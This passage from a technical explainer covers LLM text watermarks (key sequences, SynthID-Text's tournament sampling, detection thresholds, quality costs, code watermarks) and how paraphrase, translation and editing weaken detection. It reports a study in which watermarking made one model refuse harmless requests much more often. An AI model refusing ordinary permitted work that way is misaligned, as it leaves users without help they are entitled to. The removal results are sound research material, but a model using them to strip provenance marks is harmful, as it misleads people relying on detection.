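Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing the random numbers in advance instead of computing them from the text. The developer draws one long sequence of random elements and shares it with the detector. For each answer, the system starts at a random place in the sequence and uses one element per token, going back to the beginning if it reaches the end. In their strongest version, each element contains a separate number for every token in the vocabulary, and the system chooses among the tokens with Aaronson's rule. As long as the answer is shorter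 than the sequence, the system uses no element twice, so the guarantee covers the whole text.

The detector has no record of where in the sequence an answer started, so it compares blocks of the text with every stretch of the sequence and keeps the best match. One version allows for gaps, much as a spelling checker does when it compares two words, so a deleted word doesn't misalign everything after it. To judge the match, the detector can repeat the search with freshly drawn sequences that weren't used to write the text. The p-value is roughly the share of searches that match at least as well. This method needs no assumptions about the text, but 5,000 repetitions can't give a p-value below about 1 in 5,000. A false positive rate of one in a million would need about a million repetitions.

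The length of the sequence also limits how many different answers the system can give to a prompt. Kuditipudi and colleagues used a sequence of 256 elements in most of their experiments, which has only 256 starting places and so allows at most 256 different answers. After about 20 answers, the system has probably used a starting place twice. For many answers taken together to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones, the sequence has to be much longer than the length of an answer times the square of the number of answers. For 1,000 answers of 200 tokens, that product is 200 million. The detector's work grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, so the method is poorly suited to a service with millions of users.

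A distortion-free watermark is also at a disadvantage when the model's next token is highly predictable. In a sample of 200 prompts, Alpaca-7B's tokens had an average probability of 72%, compared with 41% for LLaMA-7B and 33% for OPT-1.3B. On Alpaca's answers, a green-list watermark with δ = 2 was noticeably easier to detect than the key-sequence method, although the key-sequence method had done slightly better on the other two models. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this largely to the distortion itself. A green list pushes the model towards less predictable text, which gives the watermark more randomness to work with than a distortion-free method has.

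Hu and colleagues kept the hash of the preceding tokens but replaced the green list with an operation that leaves each token's probability unchanged on average. In one version, γ-reweight (γ here is not the green fraction), the system lays the tokens end to end along a line of length 1, in an order that depends on the key. Each token's length equals its probability. The system then discards the left half of the line and doubles the length of what remains.

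If "grey" comes before "overcast", it occupies the line from 0 to 0.7, and only the part from 0.5 to 0.7 is kept. After doubling, "grey" has 40% and "overcast" has 60%. In the opposite order, "overcast" lies entirely in the discarded half, so "grey" gets 100%. The two orders are equally likely, so "grey" has 70% on average, the same as its original probability.

Hu and colleagues extend the guarantee from one token to a whole text by leaving the next token unmarked whenever a context recurs, as AutoMark does with repeated seeds. Their detector requires the model's probabilities because it compares how likely the text is with and without the mark. *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking* (2025) lists this dependence as a weakness, but later versions of the method removed it.

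**Cryptographic undetectability.** Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir set a stricter goal in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Nobody without the key and with a realistic amount of computing should be able to distinguish the marked model from the unmarked one, even after collecting many answers. The guarantee is approximate because an attacker's chance of success is negligible but not zero.

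Their scheme writes text as bits. According to lecture notes from MIT (2026), the system uses a key to compute a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each bit. It writes 1 if $u \le p$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The detector adds $\ln(1/u)$ for every 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ for every 0. The score averages 1 per bit for unmarked text and 1 plus the entropy of the model's choice, in nats, for marked text, which is about 1.69 when 0 and 1 are equally likely.

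To keep seeds from recurring, the system waits until a block of text has enough entropy that it will almost certainly never appear again. It then hashes that block to get the seed for the next one. Predictable passages therefore need longer blocks. But as Kuditipudi and colleagues point out, replacing any token in a block destroys the mark in the following block. Christ, Gunn and Zamir didn't run experiments. Later work in the same tradition uses error-correcting codes that look random to anyone without the key, so that the mark can survive changes to a constant fraction of the bits.

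### How SynthID-Text runs its tournament

SynthID-Text combines several of these ideas with a new way of choosing the token, which Dathathri and colleagues call tournament sampling. For every token, the system goes through these steps:

1. The model computes its next-token distribution, including any adjustment for temperature.
2. The system hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key to get a seed.
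3. From the seed, it computes a score of 0 or 1 for each token in each of *m* rounds. Both scores are equally likely, and the scores in one round are independent of those in the others.
4. It draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's distribution. A likely token will usually appear many times among them.
5. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss decides ties.
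6. It pairs the winners again and compares their scores for the next round, until one candidate is left. This is the next token of the text.

A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. An implementation can avoid drawing them by calculating how each round changes the probabilities.

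Take a token $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and score $g(x)$, and let $\bar g$ be the average score of a candidate, weighted by the model's probabilities. Since the scores are 0 or 1, $\bar g$ is also the chance that a randomly drawn opponent has a 1. If $x$ has a 1, it always beats an opponent with a 0 and beats an opponent with a 1 half the time, so it wins with probability $1 - \bar g/2$. If $x$ has a 0, it can win only by a coin toss against another 0, with probability $(1 - \bar g)/2$. Either of the two candidates in a pair may be $x$, so both results have to be multiplied by $2p(x)$. This gives a single formula for the probability after the round:

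$$p'(x) = p(x)\,\bigl(1 + g(x) - \bar g\bigr)$$

*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula in rounds, each starting from the probabilities the previous round produced.

SynthID-Text alters next-token probabilities under any given key. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and the key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. Then $\bar g$ is 0.5, and the probability of "grey" becomes 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%. Listing the possible pairs gives the same answer. Two draws produce grey–grey, grey–overcast, overcast–grey or overcast–overcast with equal probability, and SynthID-Text picks "grey" from every pair except the last.

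The shifts grow over several rounds. In slides about Claude's watermark, Raschka (2026) explains SynthID-Text with four words that might follow "The weather today is cold and". The table starts from the probabilities in the slides and applies three rounds with scores chosen for this example.

| Token | Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | score 0: 27.5% | score 1: 34.7% | score 0: 14.1% |
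| overcast | 30% | score 1: 46.5% | score 1: 58.6% | score 1: 82.4% |
| gloomy | 15% | score 1: 23.3% | score 0: 6.0% | score 0: 2.5% |
| cloudy | 5% | score 0: 2.8% | score 0: 0.7% | score 1: 1.0% |

"Overcast", which has a 1 in every round, rises from 30% to 82%. "Cloudy" gains in the last round but remains unlikely, because a token with few candidates at the start rarely reaches the final.

### Why the tournament averages out

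A random key gives each token a score of 1 with probability 0.5, so $g(x)$ averages 0.5 over keys. The weighted average $\bar g$ therefore also averages 0.5. These averages cancel in the formula, so the bracket averages 1 and the mean of $p'(x)$ is $p(x)$.

For the even choice between "grey" and "overcast", there are four equally likely pairs of scores. The probability of "grey" is 75% when only "grey" scores 1, 25% when only "overcast" does, and 50% in the two pairs where the scores are equal, so the average is still 50%. If "grey" starts at 70%, the four probabilities are 91%, 49%, 70% and 70%, and the average is still 70%.

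Adding more rounds doesn't change this. Each round has its own independent scores, so on average it preserves the probabilities it receives, and the whole tournament preserves the model's. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem from SynthID-Text's supplement, which covers any number of rounds, and relies on it for its own watermark.

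The cancellation requires exactly two candidates per match. With three, the 70% chance of "grey" rises to 97.3% when only "grey" has a 1 and falls to 34.3% when only "overcast" does. The average over all four cases is then 67.9%. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a separate, distortionary setting for developers who want a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality.

### The detector

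The detector recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the scores of the token that actually appears there, and averages them over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the seed at position *t*, and $g_\ell$ is the score in round $\ell$. Unmarked text should have an average score of 0.5. With 30 rounds, a 200-token text has 6,000 scores. If they are independent, the standard deviation of their average is about 0.0065, so an average of 0.53 would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the expected value. Like the green-list detector, this one doesn't need to run the language model.

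Adding rounds helps only up to a point, because each round uses up some of the entropy. When two tokens start out equally likely, the winner of the first round has a 1 in that round 62.5% of the time. That round often leaves one token more likely than the other, so the figure drops to 60.9% in the next round. A plain average gives the weaker late rounds as much weight as the early ones. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text's weighted average corrects for this by giving early rounds more weight, which detects more watermarked text at the same false positive rate.

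For most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used a third kind of score, the probability that a text has a watermark. A Bayesian detector learns from examples of marked and unmarked text how to turn the scores into this probability. It detected more watermarked text than the averages did, but it gives up some of the advantage that watermarks have over post hoc detectors. *TextSeal* (2026) argues that there is no principled way to choose a threshold for such a probability that guarantees, say, at most one false accusation in 10,000 documents. Dathathri and colleagues chose their threshold by experiment, so that 1% of human-written answers exceeded it. They also describe a version that gives no verdict on uncertain texts, which lowers the error rate on the rest.

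In its developers' comparison with Aaronson's rule, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked text of the same length, especially at low temperatures, but the two methods were closer at high entropy. Aaronson regards the schemes as extremely similar. One difference is that SynthID-Text's tournament sampling keeps some true randomness, since the same seed can still lead to different winning tokens. Both methods make repeated answers to a prompt more alike, but SynthID-Text lost less variety for a given level of detection.

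### Handling repeated contexts

SynthID-Text uses the remedy of Hu and colleagues. It records the four-token windows it has used for watermarking and leaves the next token unmarked when one repeats.

If the system keeps this record for the last *K* answers, the guarantee covers *K* texts taken together. A larger *K* leaves more tokens unmarked and gives the system more to store and check. Dathathri and colleagues chose *K* = 1 for most of their experiments, which means the system clears the record after every answer. The guarantee then covers each answer on its own, but several answers to the same prompt can resemble one another.

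The loss of signal within a single document should usually be small. He and colleagues assembled a 5,454-token technical report from human and watermarked text, and had to exclude only 231 positions, about 4%, because of repeated four-token windows. The loss would be larger in lists, tables and code.

### Speed

Watermarking also adds delay, which matters to a company that serves millions of users. On Google's chips, Gemma 7B-IT, an open Google model, took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with a 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Aaronson's rule added 0.26% and a green list 0.28%. The extra work doesn't grow with the size of the model, so the percentage increase is smaller for larger models.

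Commercial systems often speed up generation with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. A watermark can interfere by changing which drafted tokens the large model accepts. Dathathri and colleagues developed one method that keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow generation, and another that keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark. The fast method needs a watermark that is distortion-free for single tokens. In a test with Gemma 2B-IT drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B-IT, the large model accepted about as many drafted tokens with the watermark as without it.

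### The trial on 20 million Gemini responses

Google tested the distortion-free version on its chatbot Gemini. It sent a random fraction of users' queries to a model with the watermark and an equal number to the same model without it. Users could give any answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses from the two groups and compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up and the share that were thumbs-down.

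The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Google then turned the watermark on for Gemini and Gemini Advanced.

Because the system randomly assigned queries from real users, the trial is good evidence that the watermark didn't make typical answers noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about particular uses, since a small loss in one kind of request might not show up in an average over all of them. The 20 million figure also counts responses, and the number of ratings was presumably far smaller, because most people don't rate most answers. Most importantly, a thumbs-up concerns one answer at a time. This configuration is known to make different answers to the same prompt more alike, and a user who sees only one of them can't notice that.

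Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled test in which raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT to 3,000 questions that call for an explanation. The raters had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This test also compared one marked answer with one unmarked answer at a time, so it could not measure variety.

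## How much text does detection need, and what does the mark cost in quality?

The more strongly a watermark changes token probabilities, the less text a detector needs, but the more often the model chooses words it otherwise wouldn't have. Developers therefore have to trade detectability against distortion, which is how far the marked model's choices differ from the original model's.

### How many tokens it takes

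Suppose that γ = 0.5 and a share *g* of a text's tokens are green. Putting *G* = *gT* into the z-score formula gives

$$z = (2g - 1)\sqrt{T}$$

The z-score grows with the square root of the length because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to *T*, while the random variation grows only with √*T*. A text four times as long has twice the z-score. Setting *z* = 4 gives $T = 16/(2g-1)^2$.

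| Green tokens | Length at which z = 4 | Length at which 95% of texts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 tokens | about 790 tokens |
| 70% | 100 tokens | about 190 tokens |
| 85% | 33 tokens | about 55 tokens |

The last column allows for chance variation between texts. If a watermark produces 70% green tokens on average, about half of its 100-token texts fall short of the threshold, and a reliable test needs nearly twice that length. A text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach a score of 4 at this setting, even if every token is green.

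Halving the green share's surplus over 50% quadruples the amount of text detection needs. The developer influences the green share through the bias δ, but it also depends heavily on how predictable the text is.

### Spike entropy

Kirchenbauer and colleagues connect the green share to predictability through a measure they call spike entropy:

$$S(p, \kappa) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{1 + \kappa p_k}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\gamma)(e^\delta - 1)}{1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1)}$$

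Here $p_k$ is the probability of token *k* before watermarking, and κ depends only on the watermark's settings. The denominator discounts tokens with a high probability. Spike entropy is therefore lowest, at 1/(1 + κ), when one token is certain, and it approaches 1 when the probability is spread evenly over a large vocabulary. If the average over a text is at least $S^*$, the expected number of green tokens is at least

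$$\mathbb{E}[G] \ge \frac{\gamma e^\delta}{1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1)}\, T S^*$$

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, κ is 0.762 and the coefficient of *T* is 0.881. The table applies these settings to single steps with different degrees of certainty. The exact share is an average over random green lists, and the last column assumes a text made up entirely of steps like the one in that row.

| Model's probabilities | Spike entropy | Lower bound on green share | Exact green share | Length at which z = 4 |
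|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the vocabulary | 1.000 | 88% | 88% | 28 tokens |
| 50% and 50% | 0.724 | 64% | 69% | 111 tokens |
| 70% and 30% | 0.701 | 62% | 68% | 129 tokens |
| 99% and 1% | 0.574 | 51% | 52% | about 13,800 tokens |
| 100% | 0.568 | 50% | 50% | never |

The OPT-1.3B continuations had an average spike entropy of 0.807. At that entropy, the bound predicts an average of at least 142.2 green tokens out of 200, and the measured average was 159.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if every text had average entropy and an expected 159.5 green tokens, the detector would miss about 1 in 2 million. It actually missed 1.6% of the texts, which varied in entropy.

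Computer code is predictable because its syntax often leaves only one or two valid continuations. Yu, Liu and Li measured the entropy of each token in generated programs in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026). Names and constants, which a programmer can choose fairly freely, had consistently higher entropy than keywords, operators and brackets. In mathematics, the digits of a correct result allow no alternatives. Factual answers are often short as well as predictable, so a name or a date on its own carries almost no evidence of a watermark. In such texts, a detector can mostly use only the wording around the fixed parts, such as an explanation or a comment in the code.

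### What detection costs in divergence

Most developers have chosen δ and γ by trial and error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, derive formulas for choosing them. They assume that the green list holds about a share γ of the model's probability at each step, which is reasonable when the probability is spread over many tokens. Adding δ then raises the green share from γ to $\gamma' = e^\delta \gamma / (1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1))$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the marked model from the original, per token, is

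$$D = \delta\gamma' - \ln\bigl(1 + \gamma(e^\delta - 1)\bigr)$$

For a text of *T* tokens and a detection threshold $z^*$, the detection rate is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{T}(\gamma' - \gamma) - z^*\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}{\sqrt{c\,\gamma'(1-\gamma')}}\right)$$

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below the value in brackets. The constant *c* corrects for the fact that tokens depend on one another, and it would be 1 if they didn't. Wang and colleagues found that *c* was highest for Wikipedia articles, which keep to one topic and style.

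With γ = 0.5, raising δ from 1 to 2 raises the green share from 73% to 88% but triples the divergence, from 0.11 to 0.33. With δ = 1, *c* = 1 and 50 tokens, the formula gives a detection rate of about 97% at a threshold that allows 5% false positives, and about 20% at a threshold of 4.

A longer text can carry a weaker mark and still be detected. When δ is small, the surplus of green tokens is roughly γ(1 − γ)δ per token and the divergence is roughly γ(1 − γ)δ²/2. Combining these with the z-score formula gives a total divergence of about $z^2/2$, or 8 for a score of 4, however long the text is. If answers are four times as long, a developer can halve δ, which cuts the divergence per token to a quarter. This works only if the whole answer is tested, because a single paragraph has too few tokens to reach the same score with the smaller δ.

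A surprisingly large green list can also be the better choice under these formulas. For a given δ, divergence first rises with γ and then falls, so a small and a large green fraction can distort the model equally. Wang and colleagues found that the larger fraction detects better once the target detection rate is above about 80%. For example, γ = 0.9 with δ = 2.7 gives the same 97% detection rate as γ = 0.5 with δ = 1, with about 30% less divergence. With a green list this large, the watermark works mainly by steering the model away from a small set of red tokens. The useful range ends at $\gamma = T/(T + z^{*2})$, which is 0.95 for 50 tokens at a 5% false positive rate, but only 0.76 at a threshold of $z^* = 4$.

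Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023, finding that a green fraction of 0.1 gave the best balance between average z-score and perplexity on 200-token texts. Wang and colleagues instead compared detection rates with divergence on 50-token texts. Once a text has passed the detection threshold, a higher z-score raises the average but not the detection rate.

Wang and colleagues tested their formulas on three small models, GPT-2, OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, using web text, long answers to questions and Wikipedia. The measured green shares rose almost exactly in proportion to the predicted ones, with an R² of at least 0.98. However, the fitted line could have any slope, so a high R² doesn't show that the predicted values were right. For the OPT-1.3B texts of 2023, the formula predicts 88% green tokens, but the measured share was 80%.

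The calculated settings needed less divergence than those from a grid search or two earlier methods. Even with a tenth of each web text replaced by unmarked text, they kept a 95% detection rate with about 40 to 50% less divergence than the best grid-search settings. The pattern was the same on the larger Gemma-2 9B. All these tests allowed a 5% false positive rate, which is far too high for accusing anyone. The best settings for a strict threshold would be different.

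### Why perplexity is a poor guide to quality

Divergence measures how far the probabilities move, not how much worse the text becomes. The early studies mostly judged quality by perplexity. Kirchenbauer and colleagues explain that a green list raises perplexity most at steps of moderate entropy, because it can't change a choice that is already certain, and when all tokens are equally likely it only replaces one random choice with another.

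But any text that is easy to predict gets a low perplexity, which counts as good quality, even if the text is stuck in a loop. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' samples, the marked model was continuing a list of New York addresses and wrote "Haley's, 77" again and again. The perplexity was 1.48, while several fluent samples scored above 10. The z-score was 11.17, so this useless text scored well on both quality and detection.

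*Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of medical texts, found that perplexity rose steadily with watermark strength on every model but was unrelated to losses in accuracy or reasoning. According to *OpenStamp* (2026), Ajith and colleagues concluded in 2024 that perplexity can't reliably predict how a watermark affects a model's task performance.

### Reasoning and accuracy

Tests with right and wrong answers give mixed results. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) tested older models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Watermarking made every model less accurate, although exponential minimum sampling reduced accuracy less than the methods that split the vocabulary. The models were already weak at this task, solving only 15 to 31% of the problems without a watermark.

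Results for newer models are better. *TextSeal* reports tests of Qwen 3.5-27B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions. Repeated runs with different seeds and keys showed differences of about one standard deviation or less, and the GSM8K scores were all between 95.6% and 95.9%. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) introduces a watermark for such models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, a DeepSeek model scored 71.34 with this watermark and 71.52 without it, while other watermarks often caused a noticeable loss. Both papers tested their own methods, so independent results could be less favourable.

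A watermark can also make a model's written reasoning worse while leaving its final answers correct. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, accuracy on medical exam questions mostly stayed within the margin of error. The clearest exceptions were two specialised 70B models with strong watermarks, and Llama 3.1-8B more generally. But the quality of the written reasoning fell even where accuracy held. A doctor using such a system would read that reasoning, so testing accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the watermark was harmless.

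### Truthfulness and refusals

After basic training, chat models go through alignment training, which teaches them to be helpful and truthful and to refuse dangerous requests. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) examined whether a watermark disturbs this behaviour. They tested a green-list watermark and Aaronson's rule on four main models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and later checked models of up to 27 billion. They sampled at temperature 1 and found appreciable effects at temperatures above 0.6.

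The truthfulness test was a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. All four models scored lower with either watermark, and the green list lowered scores more. The effects on safety differed by model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave more unsafe answers. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer, but only because it had become overcautious. Its refusals of harmless requests, such as "How to kill a Python process", rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Aaronson's rule. With Aaronson's rule, Qwen2-7B instead refused 9.1% fewer harmless requests and gave 3.9% more unsafe answers.

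The green-list results are plausible because that method changes the model's probabilities. The results for Aaronson's rule are harder to explain. Averaged over keys, a model that uses it should refuse exactly as often as before. Verma and colleagues argue that the rule still restricts the randomness and so leads to different answers. That is true of any single answer, but the differences should cancel out across thousands of prompts with unrelated seeds.

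Repeated seeds may be the cause. Chat systems usually end every prompt with the same few formatting tokens. If the seed depends only on those tokens, every answer starts with the same random numbers, and one key could push thousands of answers towards "I'm sorry" or towards "Sure". The shift would then vary from key to key, which a test with many keys could show. A company that keeps one key for months would still be affected.

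### Generating several answers and keeping one

As a remedy, Verma and colleagues propose generating two to four marked answers and keeping the one rated highest by a reward model, which is trained to score answers by human preferences. With four candidates, every model was at least about as truthful as its unmarked version, and unsafe answers and needless refusals became less common. Detection barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B with a green list, when the reward model chose between two answers, the detector still missed about 6.5% of marked texts, with a false positive rate of 5.9%. Picking the answer with the lowest perplexity was no better than picking at random.

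Choosing the best of four answers compensates for the quality lost to the watermark but doesn't prevent the loss. The unmarked models wrote only one answer per prompt, and the same selection would have improved their output too. A company that already selects among several answers would still lose quality by adding the watermark.

*WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) makes choosing among candidate texts part of the watermarking. The system writes an answer in chunks. For each chunk, it generates one unmarked version and four marked versions with different seeds, then scores the marked versions on their similarity to the unmarked one and their share of green tokens. It adds the highest-scoring version to the text. Because the chosen seed isn't recorded, the detector counts green tokens under all four seeds and uses the highest count. This would produce extra false positives, so the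 detector corrects each chunk's p-value before combining the p-values of all the chunks.

Lin and colleagues compared WaterSearch with four green-list methods on three 7B models and ten tasks, using watermarks strong enough for about 95% of marked texts to be detected. With WaterSearch, the average quality score rose in all twelve combinations of method and model, by about 5.5 points overall, although scores on some individual tasks fell. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with the hard watermark.

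| Task | Detection rate, hard watermark | Detection rate, WaterSearch | Quality, hard watermark | Quality, WaterSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about concepts (Copen) | 79% | 96.4% | 8.9 | 28.0 |
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 72% | 95.5% | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Code completion (LCC) | 93% | 95% | 27.8 | 29.0 |
| Code completion (RepoBench-P) | 97.5% | 92% | 25.9 | 27.2 |

The gains are largest for short answers, where banning red tokens does the most harm. The gains for code are modest, and the detection rate fell on one of the two code tasks.

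Much of the improvement seems to come from having several candidates to choose from. The ordinary soft watermark scored 11.8 on average with Llama-2-7B. In a separate comparison, choosing among repeated samples from that watermark scored 15.7, and WaterSearch scored 16.4. The extra computing caused a small slowdown for short prompts and a larger one for long prompts, though two candidates were enough to beat the ordinary watermark on quality.

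### Watermarks for code

Code needs a different approach, because one wrong token can stop a program from running. A green list takes no account of grammar, so it may boost a full stop where only a bracket is valid. Yu and colleagues' method checks the grammar of the programming language before it adds any bias:

1. It splits the vocabulary into a green and a red list, as usual.
2. It works out which tokens could continue the program without a syntax error.
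3. It adds δ to green tokens that pass this check if they are keywords, operators or other parts of the program's structure.
4. It adds 2δ to those that are names or constants, where the programmer has more freedom.

The detector gives names and constants twice the weight of structural tokens. The method needs no extra training. Yu and colleagues tested it on Python, Java and Go.

They measured quality by the share of problems for which the first program passed all the tests. They measured detection by the F1 score at a false positive rate of 1%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged programs that are marked. They then varied the strength of each watermark and averaged its F1 score over the same range of quality.

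| Method | Python, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Java, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar-driven watermark | 0.811 | 0.887 | +14.3% |
| CodeIP, an earlier code watermark | 0.805 | 0.687 | +6.4% |
| Basic green list | 0.745 | 0.768 | +4.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 0.702 | 0.721 | +21.5% |

The grammar-driven method had the highest score in every setting tested, though sometimes only narrowly. If half the programs are marked, an F1 score of 0.81 at this false positive rate means that the detector finds about 69% of the marked ones. These programs were 200 tokens long. For news texts of the same length, marked using a green list with δ = 2, the detector caught 98% under a far stricter threshold.

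The time measurements come from a 3B model on a single graphics card. SynthID-Text slowed a 7B model by less than 1% on Google's chips, so the delay depends heavily on the hardware and the implementation.

### What distortion-free watermarks still cost

A distortion-free watermark avoids the average loss of quality that a green list causes, and the Gemini trial found no effect on users' ratings. But this kind of watermark is at a disadvantage on predictable text, because a developer using a green list can raise δ to strengthen the mark and accept more mistakes in the text. This may partly explain SynthID-Text's low scores on code.

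Under Aaronson's rule with a fixed key, a user who repeats a request for a poem gets the same poem back, and the system cannot choose the best of several answers. Verma and colleagues made the answers vary again by drawing the next token at random from the scores instead of always taking the highest. The changed rule is no longer exactly distortion-free. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector still missed only 2.5% of marked texts, or 3.3% when the system chose between two answers.

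## Does the mark survive editing, paraphrase and translation?

Most of the detection rates so far are for unaltered model output. In practice, people correct sentences, paste passages into their own drafts, or ask another program to rephrase or translate the whole text, and each change removes some of the evidence the detector uses.

### What an edit does to the score

Replacing one token spoils its own score and the scores of the next *h* tokens, whose seeds depend on it. Deleting a token removes its score and spoils the same *h* scores after it. Inserting a token spoils the next *h* scores and adds an unmarked token.

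If someone replaces a share *e* of the tokens at random, the share of scores that survive is about

$$(1-e)^{h+1}$$

The spoiled positions add no surplus of green tokens, so the z-score shrinks in proportion to the share of scores that survive.

The table applies this to a marked text after someone replaces a quarter of its tokens. Before the edit, 140 of its 200 tokens were green, which gives a z-score of 5.7. The last column shows the text length at which an equally strong mark would average a z-score of 4.

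| Text | Scores that survive | Expected green tokens | z-score | Length at which z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100% | 140 | 5.7 | 100 tokens |
| Edited, fixed list (h = 0) | 75% | 130 | 4.2 | about 180 tokens |
| Edited, h = 1 | 56% | 122.5 | 3.2 | about 320 tokens |
| Edited, h = 4 | 24% | 109.5 | 1.3 | about 1,800 tokens |

With a threshold of 4, only the fixed list still passes, and only barely. The other texts still carry some of the mark. The required length grows with the inverse square of the surviving share, so a long enough text would still be detectable.

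The formula assumes scattered edits. Rewriting one paragraph and leaving the others alone damages the watermark much less. If the 50 replaced tokens form a single block, only 54 positions lose their scores even with *h* = 4, and the z-score stays at 4.1.

Adding unmarked text also weakens the result. If a student puts the same 200-token passage in a 1,000-token essay, the surplus is still 40 green tokens, but the standard deviation rises from 7.1 to 15.8, so the z-score for the whole essay is only 2.5.

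### Paraphrase in the 2023 reliability study

In a 2023 reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people and an unmarked language model paraphrase marked texts, and also mixed marked passages into longer human-written documents. The watermark became weaker but remained detectable when there was enough text, because paraphrases tend to keep some phrases, and sometimes longer fragments, of the original, and a run of several unchanged tokens preserves its seeds.

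After people had heavily paraphrased the text, the detector needed an average of 800 tokens to find the watermark, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is roughly 600 English words, which is shorter than many student essays but longer than most emails and product reviews. Since 800 is an average, some texts would need to be longer.

Researchers have tried detectors that look for short marked spans within long documents that mix marked and unmarked text. This keeps the unmarked text from diluting the watermark signal. But testing many spans gives unmarked text more chances to match by accident, so the detector needs a stricter threshold to avoid more false positives.

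The robustness proof for Unigram, the watermark with a fixed green list, doesn't cover an adversary who paraphrases the text with an unmarked model. Zhao and colleagues state that their definition excludes this attack.

### Why the measured rates differ so much

Two comparisons from 2026 tested some of the same watermarks and got very different results. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* reports tests on news text and long answers from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B. One test paraphrased the text with Dipper, a paraphrasing model with settings for how many words it changes and how much it reorders them. Another translated the English text into French and back.

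*Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) used shorter texts written by Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model, paraphrased the texts or translated them into German and French.

The table gives detection rates at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. Ranges cover the four combinations of model and text type in the first study. SIR is an earlier watermark that depends on the meaning of the preceding text.

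| Watermark | Dipper paraphrase, 300 tokens | Into French and back, 300 tokens | GPT-4o-mini paraphrase, 200 tokens | Into German, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 90–98% | 78–97% | – | – |
| Green list | 78–86% | 76–91% | 20% | 3% |
| SynthID-Text | 85–91% | 94–96% | 42% | 2% |
| SIR | 80–90% | 70–83% | 63% | 21% |

Part of the difference comes from the seed window. The first study seeded the green list and SynthID-Text on one preceding token, while Schäfer and colleagues used three. If a paraphrase changed 40% of the tokens at random, 36% of the scores would survive with a one-token window and 13% with a three-token window. The texts in the second study were also a third shorter. In the first study, Dipper either changed words or reordered them, but never both.

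Translation into French and back is a mild test, probably because the small translation models used in the study translate fairly literally and restore many of the original English phrases. A text left in German has few English tokens, and the study detected token-based watermarks in only 2 to 3% of such texts, barely above the 1% expected by chance.

In a third set of tests, reported by Ai and He (2026) in *PASA*, the detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 94% on untouched text to 2% after Dipper replaced many words and heavily reordered the text. Published detection rates for SynthID-Text after paraphrasing therefore range from 2% to 91% at the same false positive rate. None of these figures can predict how well a company's own version would do, because the result depends on its window, the length of its answers and the way people rewrite them.

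Surviving edits can also be a drawback, because the mark can remain after someone changes the text's meaning. In the first study, another model reversed the sentiment of marked texts, and a separate test swapped random words. The four watermarks in the table mostly survived, and their scores revealed the tampering in at most 23% of cases.

### Seeding on meaning

Hashing the preceding words makes a watermark vulnerable to paraphrase, because changing "cold and" to "chilly and" produces an unrelated seed. Semantic watermarks replace the hash, or its input, with something that changes little when the meaning stays the same. They usually rely on an embedding model, which maps texts of similar meaning to nearby vectors.

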